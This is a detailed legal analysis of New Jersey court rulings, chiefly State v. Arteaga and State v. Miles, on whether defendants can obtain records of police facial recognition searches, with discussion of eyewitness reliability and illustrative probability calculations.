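On 29 November 2019, a man walked into a money-transfer and phone-repair shop in West New York, New Jersey. He asked an employee about sending money to South America, then went through a door behind the counter and surprised her with a handgun. He hit her with it when she tried to stop him, and escaped with $8,950. She described him as a Hispanic man in a black hat. The manager, who had not been there, watched the security video and thought she recognised him as a man who had asked her about a phone case on an earlier visit.

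Detectives sent a still from the video to the New Jersey Regional Operations Intelligence Center. An investigator there found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent all their footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective captured new stills, ran them, and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". New York police had his photograph because of two old convictions, neither for robbery. The New Jersey detectives put that photograph into two photo arrays, each with five other men. Both women picked Arteaga, but the employee hesitated for more than two minutes first.

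Arteaga first asked the trial judge to suppress these identifications. The detective had garbled the instructions, had asked the employee "One Hundred Percent?" after she chose, and had not asked whether she had discussed the robber with anyone, though she had talked about him with the manager and others. The judge found that the procedure fell short of New Jersey's rules but let the jury hear the identifications because the defence could raise the problems in cross-examination.

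Arteaga also asked for thirteen items about the face search. Prosecutors supplied two of them: New York's report on the match and the first ten candidates from each search, with their scores. They also supplied the stills and a few handwritten notes. To support his request for the other eleven, Arteaga relied on a declaration by Derek Riley, who directs computer science at the Milwaukee School of Engineering. Riley said that nobody could judge the result without knowing the model, the data used to train it, and how well it performed on this kind of face and image. Without that information, he wrote, the results were not "scientifically replicable or relevant".

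The trial judge refused to order disclosure of the records in May 2022. She reasoned that they belonged to the New York police, whom New Jersey prosecutors did not control. In her view, the search had produced "nothing more than a photograph that resembles" the robber, and the witnesses, not the software, had supplied probable cause. She also reasoned that the defence had no admissibility hearing to prepare for, because prosecutors were not offering the match at trial.

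Three appellate judges reversed her in June 2023. Judge Hany Mawla, writing for the court, held that the New York police had joined the prosecution team by running the search at New Jersey's request, and noted that prosecutors had already obtained two items from them. Mawla drew on *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020) when addressing the argument that the match was only a step towards other evidence. In that case, a firearms examiner changed his conclusion about a bullet after using new imaging software. The State said he had based his final opinion on an ordinary microscope, but the court still required a hearing on the software because it had influenced him.

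Prosecutors also said the records' value to Arteaga was "purely speculative". Mawla answered by citing an earlier New Jersey ruling that the defence has to speculate when a judge won't make the State produce the document. This is also a good answer to the Florida court that faulted Willie Lynch for not showing that photographs he had never seen resembled him.

The decision is less secure on how much to disclose. Mawla borrowed the test of particularized need from *State v. Pickett* (2021), in which prosecutors planned to have an expert testify about the results of DNA software. Mawla acknowledged that Arteaga's case was different, but ordered disclosure of all eleven remaining items without asking whether each was necessary. The decision also relies heavily on facial recognition being new and untested, a reason that will weaken as courts see more of it.

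The court did not exclude the identifications, and it allowed the trial judge to protect trade secrets, review the records privately, or hold an admissibility hearing. None of that happened, and prosecutors said they could not supply the records, largely because the search had taken place in another state, according to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He said he had been visiting relatives in Croton-on-Hudson, New York, on the day of the robbery, but the family friend who could have confirmed it had died of COVID-19. He pleaded guilty in return for a sentence close to the time he had served, and got out in November 2023.

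No court will now decide whether the match was right. The defendant's guilty plea is weak evidence that it was, because he could go home to his children soon if he pleaded guilty but faced more time in jail if he didn't. Prosecutors did not appeal, so the ruling bound New Jersey's trial courts until June 2026, when Fasciale (2026), writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *State v. Tybear Miles*, narrowed it and rejected any fixed list of thirteen items.

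### The thirteen items

The table groups Arteaga's requests by kind, including the two that prosecutors had already answered.

| Records | What Arteaga requested | What a defence lawyer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Name, maker, version and year; results in NIST's tests | Whether police used a leading program or an outdated one |
| Error rates | How often the program matches the wrong person or misses the right one, and how anyone measured this | Whether the figures come from good mugshots or from images like the one in the case |
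| Source code | The code itself; the facial measurements the program uses and their weights | Programming mistakes, or features that count for too much |
| Probe image | The original and every edited copy, with a list of the edits | Whether an analyst altered or invented part of the face |
| Candidates | The matched photograph with its rank or score; the scoring scale; the top twenty candidates | Whether the defendant came first, and by how much; who else looked like the culprit |
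| Database | Size, sources, age of photographs, upkeep, access and privacy rules | Whether the culprit was likely to be in it |
| Analyst | The report and notes; name, training and qualifications | How the analyst chose, and whether anyone had taught her to compare faces |

Some of these requests could have mattered a good deal in Arteaga's case. Frascella, Wiener and colleagues submitted *Brief of Amici Curiae* to the court in 2022 for NACDL, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The brief reported that New York had run each of several stills through programs from NEC and Rank One Computing. The photograph that became the "possible match" appeared on only some of the resulting lists. The analyst evidently trusted some searches more than others, and nobody told the defence why. The version of the software matters too. In NIST's tests,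 Rank One's 2018 program missed the right person in 14.3 per cent of searches, and its 2022 program in 0.7 per cent.

The intelligence centre could have confirmed in one line whether Arteaga's photograph was in the New Jersey database, and that could have explained the failed search there. If he was in the database, a trained investigator had the chance to pick him and didn't, much like a witness who fails to choose the defendant from a line-up. Frascella and colleagues say this would suggest either that he was not the robber or that the still was too poor to use. If he was not in the database, the failed search is not evidence about him either way. He may well not have been in it, since he came from Queens and said he had never been to New Jersey.

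The analyst's notes matter because every wrong face she reviews is a chance to make a mistake. Sellitti and Lerer repeat a calculation by the National Academy of Sciences in which an analyst wrongly accepts only 1 per cent of the non-matching faces she sees. If she reviews 50 candidates and the culprit is not among them, the chance that she accepts at least one is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40 per cent. New York's system returns 200 or more candidates, and if she reviews 200 the chance is 87 per cent. These figures are rough, because they assume that her mistakes are independent and that she is equally likely to accept any wrong face. Even so, a lawyer would want to know how far down the list she went.

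The request for source code is harder to defend. The defence expert wanted to check it for flaws in the program's design and training. But a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on millions of numbers learned from training photographs, so reading the code would rarely explain why one face outranked another. The defence would learn more by running the same version of the program on images of similar quality, which would also expose less of the vendor's work. The request for measurements and "nodal points" probably doesn't fit the software, because it applies to older programs that measured distances between facial features. Sellitti and Lerer themselves note that neural networks have been replacing those programs.

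### Challenging the eyewitness

Mawla wrote that the defence could use the records to impeach the witnesses (attack the reliability of what they say). A photo array built around a mistaken match leaves the witness "with no actual perpetrator to choose", and witnesses often choose someone anyway.

Sellitti and Lerer point out that an accurate program causes a different problem. If police choose the other five photographs in the ordinary way, an innocent suspect whom the program found will probably look more like the culprit than anyone else in the array does, and a witness with an honest but imperfect memory will be drawn to him.

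A little algebra separates the two problems. Let $p$ be the probability that the suspect in the array is the culprit, $h$ the chance that the witness picks him if he is, and $f$ the chance that she picks him if he is innocent. When she does pick him, the probability that she is right is

$$\frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f}.$$

If, to use invented numbers, $p$ is 50 per cent, $h$ is 50 per cent and $f$ is 10 per cent, her choice is right 83 per cent of the time. If poor searches put the culprit in only one array in five, that figure falls to 56 per cent. If the culprit is still in half the arrays but the searches find such close look-alikes that $f$ rises to 25 per cent, it falls to 67 per cent. With both problems it is 33 per cent, although the witness is just as observant and the officer just as careful in all four cases.

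Prosecutors reply that judges already have a procedure for testing photo arrays. In *Arteaga* the judge had used it and admitted the identifications, and Mawla agreed with her. But a suppression hearing settles only whether the jury may hear the witness. The jury still has to decide whether to believe the witness, and the probability that police had the right man in the array is relevant to that decision.

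In *State v. Branch* (2005), New Jersey's Supreme Court stopped officers from telling jurors that they had put a defendant in an array "upon information received", because the phrase hints at secret evidence of guilt. A defence lawyer who tells the jury about the face search gives up some of that protection, so, like Lynch's lawyer, she needs to see the records of the search before deciding whether to mention it.

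This argument supports disclosing some items more than others. To argue that the array was unfair to a look-alike, the defence needs to know that police ran a search and how they chose the other photographs. To argue that the culprit was probably missing, it needs the probe image, the scores and some facts about the database, but source code doesn't help with either point.

The argument is also much weaker when the witness knows the defendant well. In *Brief of Amici Curiae*, filed in *Miles* in 2025 for the ACLU, the Innocence Project and others, Nandagopalan, Reisman and colleagues say no identification is truly independent once police have run a face search, because the software finds look-alikes who can fool even people familiar with the accused. They cite Steven Talley, whom police arrested for two bank robberies in Denver after his estranged wife identified him from security video.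 He had alibis for both. But Talley's name came from people who had seen the video on the news, not from software, and one case cannot show how often relatives make this mistake.

### Pointing to another candidate

A candidate list names people who might be the culprit. Sellitti and Lerer suggest that another candidate might have ranked first if the analyst had edited the probe image differently or used a better program. The defence could find out where the other candidates were on the day of the crime, and ask detectives in front of the jury why they had not done so.

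The prosecution has a strong reply. A candidate list consists of look-alikes by design, and at most one person on a list of 200 can be the man in the picture. A place on the list is therefore very weak evidence against any one of them, and judges generally exclude claims that someone else committed the crime unless something connects that person to it. Innocent people whose booking photographs appear on the list also have an interest in not being named at a stranger's trial.

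But the defendant was on the candidate list too. If being on it is weak evidence against the other candidates, it is also weak evidence against him, and the case depends on whatever evidence came afterwards. When that evidence is that a witness who did not know him picked him from a photo array, a close look-alike weakens it even if the look-alike had nothing to do with the crime, because the witness might have picked the look-alike just as readily.

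Rouse describes a case in which this happened without any software. A court convicted Richard Jones of armed robbery in 2000 after a witness identified him, and he spent 17 years in prison. Other prisoners kept telling him he looked like a man named Richard Amos. When someone showed the witness photographs of the two men side by side, the witness could not tell them apart, and the court vacated the conviction. Amos had also lived at an address involved in the crime. Jones learned about his double by luck, but a face search produces a set of possible doubles in every case, and police already have their photographs.

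A lawyer with only a photograph can argue that the witness may have confused two men. If she also has the other man's name, she can look for evidence like the address, which might persuade a judge to let the jury hear that he could be guilty. Courts could deal with the privacy problem by releasing names only to the defence lawyer, and only for candidates who scored close to the defendant or whom the analyst seriously considered.

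### Attacking the investigation

A defence lawyer may also argue that jurors should trust the results of an investigation less because the police were careless. In *Kyles v. Whitley*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a jury could "count the sloppiness of the investigation" against the prosecution's evidence. Arteaga's lawyer could have asked why detectives turned down New Jersey's offer to try a better still, and why New York's analyst discounted the lists on which Arteaga did not appear. The report from New York warned that the match was "merely a lead" and called for further investigation, so she could also have asked what the detectives did besides showing his photograph to two witnesses.

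Prosecutors answer that a poor start doesn't matter if police end up with good evidence. In *Miles* they added that an informant's information would have led to the defendant anyway. Sellitti and Lerer reply that discovery has no exception for evidence the State could have done without. In their view, prosecutors must disclose whatever is relevant, and a record's importance matters only when a judge decides how to remedy its absence. The judge might only instruct the jury if the record was trivial, or might dismiss the charges if the trial could not be fair without it.

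The argument holds in New Jersey, whose rules make relevance the test for disclosure. It is weaker in states with narrower rules, where a defendant may have to rely on *Brady* and show that the search records could have changed the verdict. It also has no obvious limit, since almost any discarded tip or unanswered phone call could make an investigation look careless. But the case for disclosure is stronger for a face search that supplied the defendant's name than for most of those, because every later step against him followed from the search.

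Nandagopalan and colleagues want a fixed rule of disclosure, partly because they don't think prosecutors should decide which records would help the other side. A defendant who has to explain why he needs the records may give away his defence. They cite *United States v. Delisfort* (2025), in which an Army appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case after the government failed to disclose information about a face search in time. The trial judge had found that the defence was worse off for having to reveal its strategy to prove the violation. A judge could often avoid this by hearing the defence's reasons in private.

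### The drug dog in *Florida v. Harris*

American courts already let defendants challenge a drug-detection dog's alert, even though the dog cannot testify. In 2006, a Florida officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck and walked a drug-detection dog around it. The dog signalled at the driver's door, and the officer searched the truck and found methamphetamine ingredients. When Harris challenged the search, Florida's Supreme Court held that the State had to produce a set list of records, including how often the dog had been wrong in the field.

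The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that list in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). It held that a dog's good performance in certification or training can be reason enough to trust its alert, but that the defendant "must have an opportunity to challenge" the evidence of reliability, by questioning the handler or calling defence witnesses. A federal appeals court had already treated a dog's training and certification records as discoverable in *United States v. Cedano-Arellano* (2003), because the defence needed the records to question the handler.

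The comparison with a drug dog's alert appeals to the defence because an alert, like a facial recognition match, only tells police where to look. Jurors convict on the drugs, but the defence can still challenge the dog's record. Prosecutors can answer that the alert in *Harris* was the legal basis for the search, so the judge had to decide whether it amounted to probable cause. In *Arteaga*, the trial judge found that the witnesses supplied probable cause. *Harris* therefore applies most directly when police arrest someone on the match itself, as they did with Nijeer Parks.

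The defence also has more need to challenge a face search than a drug dog's alert. When an officer opens the truck, the dog's alert can't affect whether drugs are there. But if the software returned the wrong person because he looks like the culprit, a witness may identify him for the same reason when police show her his face.

*Harris* gives little support to an automatic list of thirteen items, because the Court rejected a similar list. The Court favoured evidence from controlled testing, which for a face search would mean the program's results on comparable images and the analyst's results on a proficiency test. Police may have trouble producing the analyst's results. Frascella and colleagues wrote in 2022 that analysts had no nationally recognised certification or measure of competence, and that public records requests had revealed nothing about what New York's training involved.

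## The case for limited disclosure decided case by case

New Jersey's Supreme Court unanimously took a middle position in *State v. Miles* on 24 June 2026. Prosecutors must normally tell the defence which face search program police used and how they used it, even if the jury will never hear about the search. But a defendant who wants source code or other trade secrets has to show a specific reason for needing them. The main argument for drawing the line there is that the basic records are easy to copy and could matter in almost any case of mistaken identity, while source code is hard to get and would help far fewer defendants.

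### The shooting on Stegman Parkway

At about 10 p.m. on 5 June 2021, someone shot and killed Ahmad McPherson on a pavement in Jersey City. A bystander handed an officer a note saying that the shooter had dreadlocks and the last name Collins.

The next day, according to Fasciale's opinion for the court, police showed a confidential informant street-camera video recorded about two blocks away, a few minutes before the shooting. The informant had not seen the crime but recognised two men in the video, both with long dreadlocks, as "Fat Daddy" and "Parkz". The informant also told police both men's Instagram names, and the name, address and car of Fat Daddy's former girlfriend.

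An officer saved Fat Daddy's Instagram profile picture and used it as the probe image in a face search system belonging to a New York and New Jersey anti-drug programme. He recorded "a positive match" for Tybear Miles in his report. The informant later looked at Miles's mugshot and said that this was Fat Daddy. Police usually search with a picture of the culprit, but here they used the profile picture of a man whose nickname they already had, and got a legal name from the search.

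Detectives then interviewed four people, none of whom had seen the shooting. Miles's sister and his former girlfriend each recognised him in stills from a grocery store's camera, recorded about ninety minutes before the killing. A local man recognised "Fat Daddy" in the same footage. A resident had heard an argument and gunshots but could not say who fired. A doorbell camera recorded the sound of two shots while six men from the victim's group were in view and the victim and a man with dreadlocks were out of the frame. The six men then ran east, and the man with dreadlocks walked west.

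A grand jury charged Miles with murder, although no witness had named him as the shooter. Prosecutors gave his lawyer four pages of results from two searches, each listing ten candidates without scores. Sellitti and Lerer report that NEC's program ranked Miles eighth, behind several other people, while Rank One's top five results were five different photographs of him.

It is hard to tell why the programs disagreed. They may have searched different databases, one may have been an old version, or someone may have edited the picture between searches. Sellitti and Lerer argue that having several photographs of Miles in the database skewed the results against him. Extra photographs give him more chances to appear on a list, but they would not by themselves put all five of his ahead of everyone else's. The Rank One result suggests that the resemblance lay in his face and not the lighting or pose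 of one photograph, though a close look-alike could produce the same pattern.

### What the two sides told the court

Miles's lawyer copied the thirteen requests from *Arteaga* word for word, and in October 2024 the trial judge granted all of them. Prosecutors appealed, calling the search an "investigatory tool" that they would not use at trial and saying the informant's information alone would have led detectives to Miles. That is plausible, since detectives could have visited the former girlfriend without the software. But the trial judge found the order of events unclear, and the two sides still disagreed about whether police would have interviewed the same witnesses without the match.

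In *Letter in Lieu of Brief on Behalf of the State*, Signorelli (2025) accepted that the defence should have the police report, the probe image and the candidate list, and compared these records to the other photographs in a photo array. Prosecutors had already handed them over. Signorelli argued that Miles's lawyer could use them to ask officers why they had not investigated the other candidates, or anyone named Collins. Signorelli also wrote that the idea that software had led Miles's own sister to misidentify him "borders on absurdity".

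New Jersey's Attorney General, who supervises the county prosecutors, took a similar position. The Attorney General conceded that it is prudent to disclose "basic information" about an investigative search, meaning the image police submitted, the matches returned, and the general context. Such information is more likely to help a particular defendant and is much easier to produce. The Attorney General wanted the defendant to establish a "strong need" for anything more.

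Silberman (2025), in *Brief on Behalf of Tybear Miles*, quoted the Attorney General as requiring a defendant to show "a significant risk" that police had misidentified an innocent person. Silberman replied that the defence needed the records to show that risk. He also denied that New Jersey's discovery rules contain an exception for investigative tools. If prosecutors had to disclose only what they planned to use at trial, he wrote, there could be no *Brady* violations, because *Brady* concerns evidence favourable to the defence that prosecutors did not use.

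Silberman is right that disclosure cannot depend on whether prosecutors plan to use the material at trial. But his argument does not settle how much a defendant should get, and the prosecutors had already handed over the records whose disclosure is easiest to justify. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the defence should also get the program's name, version, error rates and source code, and information about the database and the person who ran the search.

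### Two categories of records

New Jersey courts call the state's approach to discovery open-file. A defendant is entitled to relevant material, meaning material with some tendency to prove or disprove a fact that matters to the case. Fasciale applied that standard and ordered disclosure of two categories of records.

The first category identifies the tools, including the program's name, maker, version and year, its main performance figures, and information about the database and the operator. The second covers how police used the tools, including the original probe image, any edited copies, and the photographs that matched it. The court reversed the order to disclose source code and other proprietary information, but left Miles free to ask again.

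| What the court did | Items from the *Arteaga* list |
|---|---|
| Named the item as one to disclose | Program name, maker and version (1); NIST results (5); edited probe images (7); ranks or scores and their scale (9); analyst's report (12); analyst's name and training (13) |
| Described the material without giving its number | Original probe image (6); publicly available error rates (part of 4); database information (at least part of 11) |
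| Noted that prosecutors had partly complied | Matched photograph with its rank or score (8); candidate list (10) |
| Reversed the order for now | Source code (2) |
| Left unclear | Facial measurements and their weights (3); unpublished error data (the rest of 4) |

In its numbering, the court grouped the NIST results with the records of how police used the software, where the original probe image would fit better. This may be a slip, but it makes little difference because the court's descriptions cover both items.

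The court rejected the thirteen-item checklist but wrote that this basic information "will, in most cases, constitute the minimum necessary" to protect a fair trial. In practice, that is a shorter checklist that allows exceptions. A prosecutor might claim one if, for example, a search returned no useful candidates and detectives found the defendant another way.

### Three reasons the records were relevant

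The court held that the records of how police used the software could help Miles attack the identifications, challenge the investigation, and argue that someone else was guilty. The facts support some of these reasons more strongly than others.

Fasciale stressed that nobody had identified Miles as the shooter. That is a gap in the prosecution's case, but it does not explain how a program's error rate could make his sister's recognition of him less reliable. The argument is stronger against the informant's identification, because police showed the informant a single mugshot supplied by the search. Sellitti and Lerer cite advice from the American Psychological Association that police have no reasonable excuse for showing a witness one photograph when they could build an array. Signorelli answered that the advice concerns witnesses who don't know the suspect, whereas this informant knew the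 suspect as Fat Daddy and knew his Instagram account and his former girlfriend's address. The defence disputes how well the informant knew him, because police disclosed little about their relationship.

The records are most clearly relevant to the quality of the investigation. The officer reported "a positive match", but one of the two programs had ranked other people above Miles. Miles's lawyer could ask the officer whether he knew this, and why he preferred one list to the other. The informant had named two men with dreadlocks and supplied an Instagram account for each. It is unclear whether police searched for Parkz. If they didn't, a jury might want to know why, especially since the bystander's note said the shooter had dreadlocks and gave him a different name from Miles's.

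The argument that someone else was the culprit is weaker. The other candidates resembled Fat Daddy's profile picture, which is not a picture of the shooter. One of them would be a plausible suspect only if he, rather than Miles, was Fat Daddy, and the informant had said that Miles was Fat Daddy. The note naming Collins is a better starting point for that defence, and prosecutors had already disclosed it.

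A weak reason can be enough at this stage, because the court asked only whether the records were potentially relevant. A judge could later keep some of the material from the jury. The same standard applies to everything else in a New Jersey police file, and the court saw no reason to treat a face search differently, though prosecutors may think the standard too generous.

### The test for trade secrets

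The test for proprietary information comes from *State v. Pickett*, a 2021 decision of New Jersey's Appellate Division. Prosecutors planned to call an expert who had used complex software to conclude that the defendant's DNA was present at a murder scene. The defence wanted the source code to challenge the software at an admissibility hearing, and the court granted access.

*Pickett* set out two steps. First, whoever wants to keep the information secret must show good cause, by showing that it is confidential or proprietary. The burden then shifts to the defendant to show a particularized need for it. The judge considers four factors:

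1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering a party to try to produce the information, including how far expert testimony supports the request;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court could protect the company's intellectual property, for example with a protective order;
4. any other relevant facts of the case.

The trial judge in *Miles* had skipped both steps, treating *Arteaga* as if it entitled every defendant to the code. The first step would probably be easy for source code, which companies rarely publish, but it would be much harder for a version number or an officer's training record.

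Miles would do badly on the first factor now because he had no expert. The public defenders sent the justices Derek Riley's declaration from *Arteaga*, but Signorelli objected that Miles could not "piggyback" on a report from another case. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed his own brief in *Miles*, wrote that source code and lists of facial measurements "would not be particularly useful" with current neural networks. Miles's own lawyer told the justices, "I don't know that the source code is totally relevant to me."

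His request looked specific, but he had taken it from another man's case. He would do better on the second factor if he named one of the two programs and the question he wanted to answer, such as why NEC's software ranked other faces higher. The third factor probably favours him, since a judge could restrict access to the code to one defence expert under a protective order. However, neither company filed a brief, so the court did not hear what protection they would accept.

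The case for disclosure is weaker because prosecutors will not offer the match at trial and two people who knew Miles well recognised him. But two programs produced quite different results for the same man, which gives Miles a better reason than most defendants have to examine how they work.

Miles would probably lose if a judge applied the test today, but the court called the question premature and sent it back instead of deciding it. The New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police had argued that *Pickett* gives access to proprietary information only when prosecutors rely on the software at trial. For investigative searches, the chiefs wanted a defendant to show an "intolerable risk of suggestiveness" in the identification. Prosecutors had already promised not to use the match, so if the court had accepted the chiefs' limit on *Pickett*, it would have had nothing to send back. The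 court did not explicitly reject that limit, but that is the natural reading of its decision. Prosecutors in New Jersey therefore can't defeat even a request for trade secrets just by calling the search a lead.

The chiefs had a stronger argument when they criticised *Arteaga*'s use of *State v. Ghigliotty*, the case about bullet-imaging software. The *Ghigliotty* court ordered the hearing that Mawla cited, but it also cancelled an order to disclose the algorithms because the defence had shown no concrete need for them. Mawla did not discuss the cancelled order, and *Miles* follows the whole decision more closely.

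### Contesting reliability without the code

A defendant can contest much of a program's reliability without reading its code. Rank One's program improved greatly in NIST's tests between 2018 and 2022, and police searched for Fat Daddy in 2021, so the version number alone may be very useful to the defence.

A defence lawyer should also be able to get the police agency's choice of settings under the second category, because it is part of how the agency used the tool. According to Fasciale's summary of King's brief, agencies often relax or remove the controls that support accuracy, such as the score threshold, when they use the software for investigations.

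The person who chose the match may deserve more scrutiny than the software. Sellitti and Lerer cite a 2015 experiment in which David White and colleagues gave people candidate lists under conditions similar to real casework. The participants did so badly that the researchers suggested the whole process might be about half as reliable as tests of the software alone imply. The operator's training record is directly relevant to this problem, unlike the software's source code.

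But an expert who receives the program's name and its NIST results knows only how it performed on NIST's pictures, which may not be much like the picture in the case. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, whose members include the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, recommends that agencies test their systems with their own data. If an agency did so, the company might claim the results are proprietary, and the court mentioned only "publicly available documentation" of error rates. If the agency never ran such a test, a defence lawyer can at least tell the jury that it didn't.

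The defence would probably learn more from running the search again than from examining the source code, but neither category lets it do so. A company might claim that access to a working copy is proprietary too. Miles would then have to satisfy *Pickett*, though he would probably find that easier than for source code.

### Showing need before seeing the records

Silberman objects that a defendant cannot show need without the records. This objection is strongest against the Attorney General's test, because a defendant who must first show a significant risk of misidentification may need the candidate list, the edits and the scores to do so. *Miles* removes most of this circularity by ordering disclosure in two stages. The defence gets the basic records by showing only that they are relevant, and can then use them to explain why it needs more.

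The second stage still takes time and money. Miles first asked for the records in June 2024. According to New Jersey Courts' *A-41-24 State v. Tybear Miles (090275)* (2025), the Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal in March 2025 and heard argument a year later. The public defenders stated in their December 2025 brief that Miles was in custody. If he now wants proprietary information, he will need to find and pay an expert, apply again, and perhaps wait through another appeal. Arteaga pleaded guilty without receiving the records he had won, and other jailed defendants will also have to choose between pleading guilty and waiting for records.

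The best argument for a fixed list is that it would be faster. But the list itself caused part of the delay in *Miles*, because it included source code, which gave prosecutors a good reason to appeal. If prosecutors now hand over the basic records promptly, most defendants should get useful material sooner than they would have under *Arteaga*.

### When nobody can find the records

Prosecutors may be unable to produce even the basic records in *Miles*. In August 2024 they told the trial judge that the New York and New Jersey facial recognition unit had "no file" on the search, and that the state's regional intelligence centre had none either. They offered to supply a sworn explanation within two weeks but, according to Silberman, never did. In November they conceded they could obtain only the photographs from the search. The New Jersey State Police also wrote that it had no record of any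 request connected with the case.

Yet the two candidate lists exist, so someone ran the searches. The officer's report may explain the missing file. He wrote that he imported the picture himself, and if he also chose the match, he would not have needed to send a request to an analyst. He could then testify about what he did and about his training, even if no agency kept a record.

In a footnote, the justices left it to the trial judge to choose a remedy if prosecutors cannot produce the two categories of records. *Arteaga* gives no guidance on that choice, because prosecutors there had already lost the appeal when they told the court that they could not obtain the records, and the case ended in a plea.

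Sellitti and Lerer would match the remedy to the importance of the missing records. In increasing order of severity, a judge could tell jurors that they may assume the missing records would have hurt the prosecution, exclude evidence closely tied to the search, or dismiss the case. In *Miles*, a jury instruction seems the best fit, and it would be hard to justify excluding the sister's identification, which she could have made without any software. The argument for excluding identifications would be much stronger in a case like *Arteaga*, where the witnesses chose from arrays built around the match.

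The remedy also affects how police behave in later cases. If prosecutors face no consequences when records are lost, a department that keeps no records is better off than one that keeps them carefully. Prosecutors sometimes tell defendants to subpoena the records themselves, but in at least one case the State Police told a defence lawyer that it would not release documents without prosecutors' approval.

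### The ruling's reach outside New Jersey

Supporters of disclosure welcomed the decision. In Knapp's *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use* (2026), Dillon Reisman of the ACLU of New Jersey called it "a major victory for civil liberties" and one of the first rulings of its kind from a state's highest court. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) praised the decision's commitment to transparency, although EPIC wants to ban police use of the technology altogether. In the trade press, Biometric Update's *NJ Supreme Court upholds police FRT disclosure requirement* noted that the court had partly sided with the State by excluding source code from disclosure.

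Courts in other states do not have to follow the ruling, and many have narrower discovery rules. New Jersey's judges can order discovery beyond the written rules when fairness requires it, and the state Supreme Court defers to them unless they abuse that discretion. If Miles had to rely on *Brady* alone, he might fail its materiality test, as Willie Lynch did in Florida, because Miles's sister identified him.

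A judge in another state who wants to order disclosure can still rely on part of the reasoning. Fasciale cited the federal and state constitutions as well as New Jersey's discovery rule, and wrote that without the basic records Miles would lose his right "to present a meaningful defense", which defendants have in every state. But the opinion does not separate what the constitutions require from what New Jersey's generous rule adds, so a prosecutor can argue that the decision rested mainly on the rule.

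That summer, the same court also ordered a hearing on the reliability of a much older technique, fingerprint analysis, in the burglary case *State v. Lee*. *The Last Days of June in the Supreme Court* (2026) summarises the decision alongside *Miles*. The defendant in *Lee* had tried to bar fingerprint analysis as evidence, whereas *Miles* gives defendants records about a face search but no hearing on whether the method works.

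News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no decision that follows or rejects *Miles*, though trial judges' discovery orders often go unpublished. New Jersey's legislature may act before the courts settle the details. In November, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) reported that the sponsors of proposed legislation wanted to learn how police use the technology before deciding what restrictions it needs.

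## Whether later evidence independently checks a match

Prosecutors who call a match only a lead assume that the evidence police gathered afterwards would have exposed a mistake. The search matters little at trial if they are right, but the defence has a strong reason to examine it if the mistake that produced the match can also produce the later evidence.

Suppose police are investigating an innocent man who looks like the culprit. Evidence checks the match independently if his resemblance to the culprit doesn't make that evidence more likely to turn up. Looking like a car thief doesn't make his DNA more likely to be found in the stolen car, but it may well lead a stranger who saw the thief to pick his photograph.

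### Suspects chosen for their looks

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud. Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, contrasts that mistake with a false match from a face search. The fingerprint match did not depend on facial resemblance, so Mayfield was no more likely than anyone else to look like Daoud. A witness who had seen Daoud would have had no reason to pick Mayfield from a photo array, and if she hadn't picked him, that might have exposed the error.

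An innocent person found through a face search was selected for looking like the culprit. Fitzgerald groups face searches with composite sketches and chance sightings in the street, and considers eyewitnesses less reliable in these cases than when a fingerprint or a police dog led to the suspect. One of his examples is Thomas Haynesworth, whom a crime victim pointed out on the street. Four more victims then picked him from police line-ups, and all five were wrong.

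The Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups* recounts how Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University, compares a line-up to an experiment. The investigator's hypothesis is that the suspect committed the crime. She tests it by placing him among people she knows to be innocent and asking the witness to find the culprit. The experiment is useful only if the result tends to be different when the hypothesis is false. Biometric Update reported that Wells objects to arrays built around a face search because a search on a grainy image is very likely to find people who closely resemble the culprit, and a victim who is then shown one of them can easily mistake that person for the culprit too.

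### How much an identification is worth

When a witness picks the suspect, her choice multiplies the odds that he is guilty by $h/f$, where $h$ is the chance that she would pick a guilty suspect and $f$ is the chance that she would pick an innocent one.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that half of all leads are right, so the odds of guilt start at one to one, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 50 per cent of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time, an identification multiplies the odds by ten and makes guilt about 91 per cent likely. If they pick an innocent look-alike 25 per cent of the time, an identification only doubles the odds and makes guilt about 67 per cent likely.

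Rates have been measured for two of these inputs. Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025), in *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, showed 1,584 students short videos of staged thefts and then arrays of six, nine or twelve photographs. When the thief was in the array, 59 per cent of choices were correct. When he was not, the students picked somebody 29.9 per cent of the time. If those picks were spread evenly over six people, any one innocent suspect would be picked about 5 per cent of the time.

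No published experiment seems to have measured how often witnesses pick a look-alike found by facial recognition software, so the 25 per cent is a guess. It is not unreasonably high, because if the suspect is the only person in the array who looks much like the culprit, most of the witnesses who choose wrongly will choose him. The table combines this guess with the measured rates.

| Situation | Guilt likely if an innocent suspect would look ordinary | Guilt likely if he would be a look-alike |
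|---|---|---|
| Half of leads right, one witness picks him | 92% | 70% |
| One lead in five right, one witness picks him | 75% | 37% |
| Half of leads right, two witnesses pick him | 99% | 85% |
| One lead in five right, two witnesses pick him | 97% | 58% |

The rows with two witnesses assume that they saw the crime separately and have not influenced each other. Even then, the second identification is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second witness may be responding to the same resemblance. Haynesworth must have looked much more like the attacker than the table allows for, because if each victim had a 25 per cent chance of wrongly picking him, all five would do so only about once in a thousand times. A witness would pick a perfect double as often as the culprit, so her choice would not help the police work out whether they had the right man.

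The students watched a video and saw the array within minutes, but real witnesses may be frightened during the crime and may wait weeks to see an array, so the percentages can't be applied to any particular case. The comparison between the columns is more reliable because it depends only on witnesses being more likely to pick someone who looks like the culprit.

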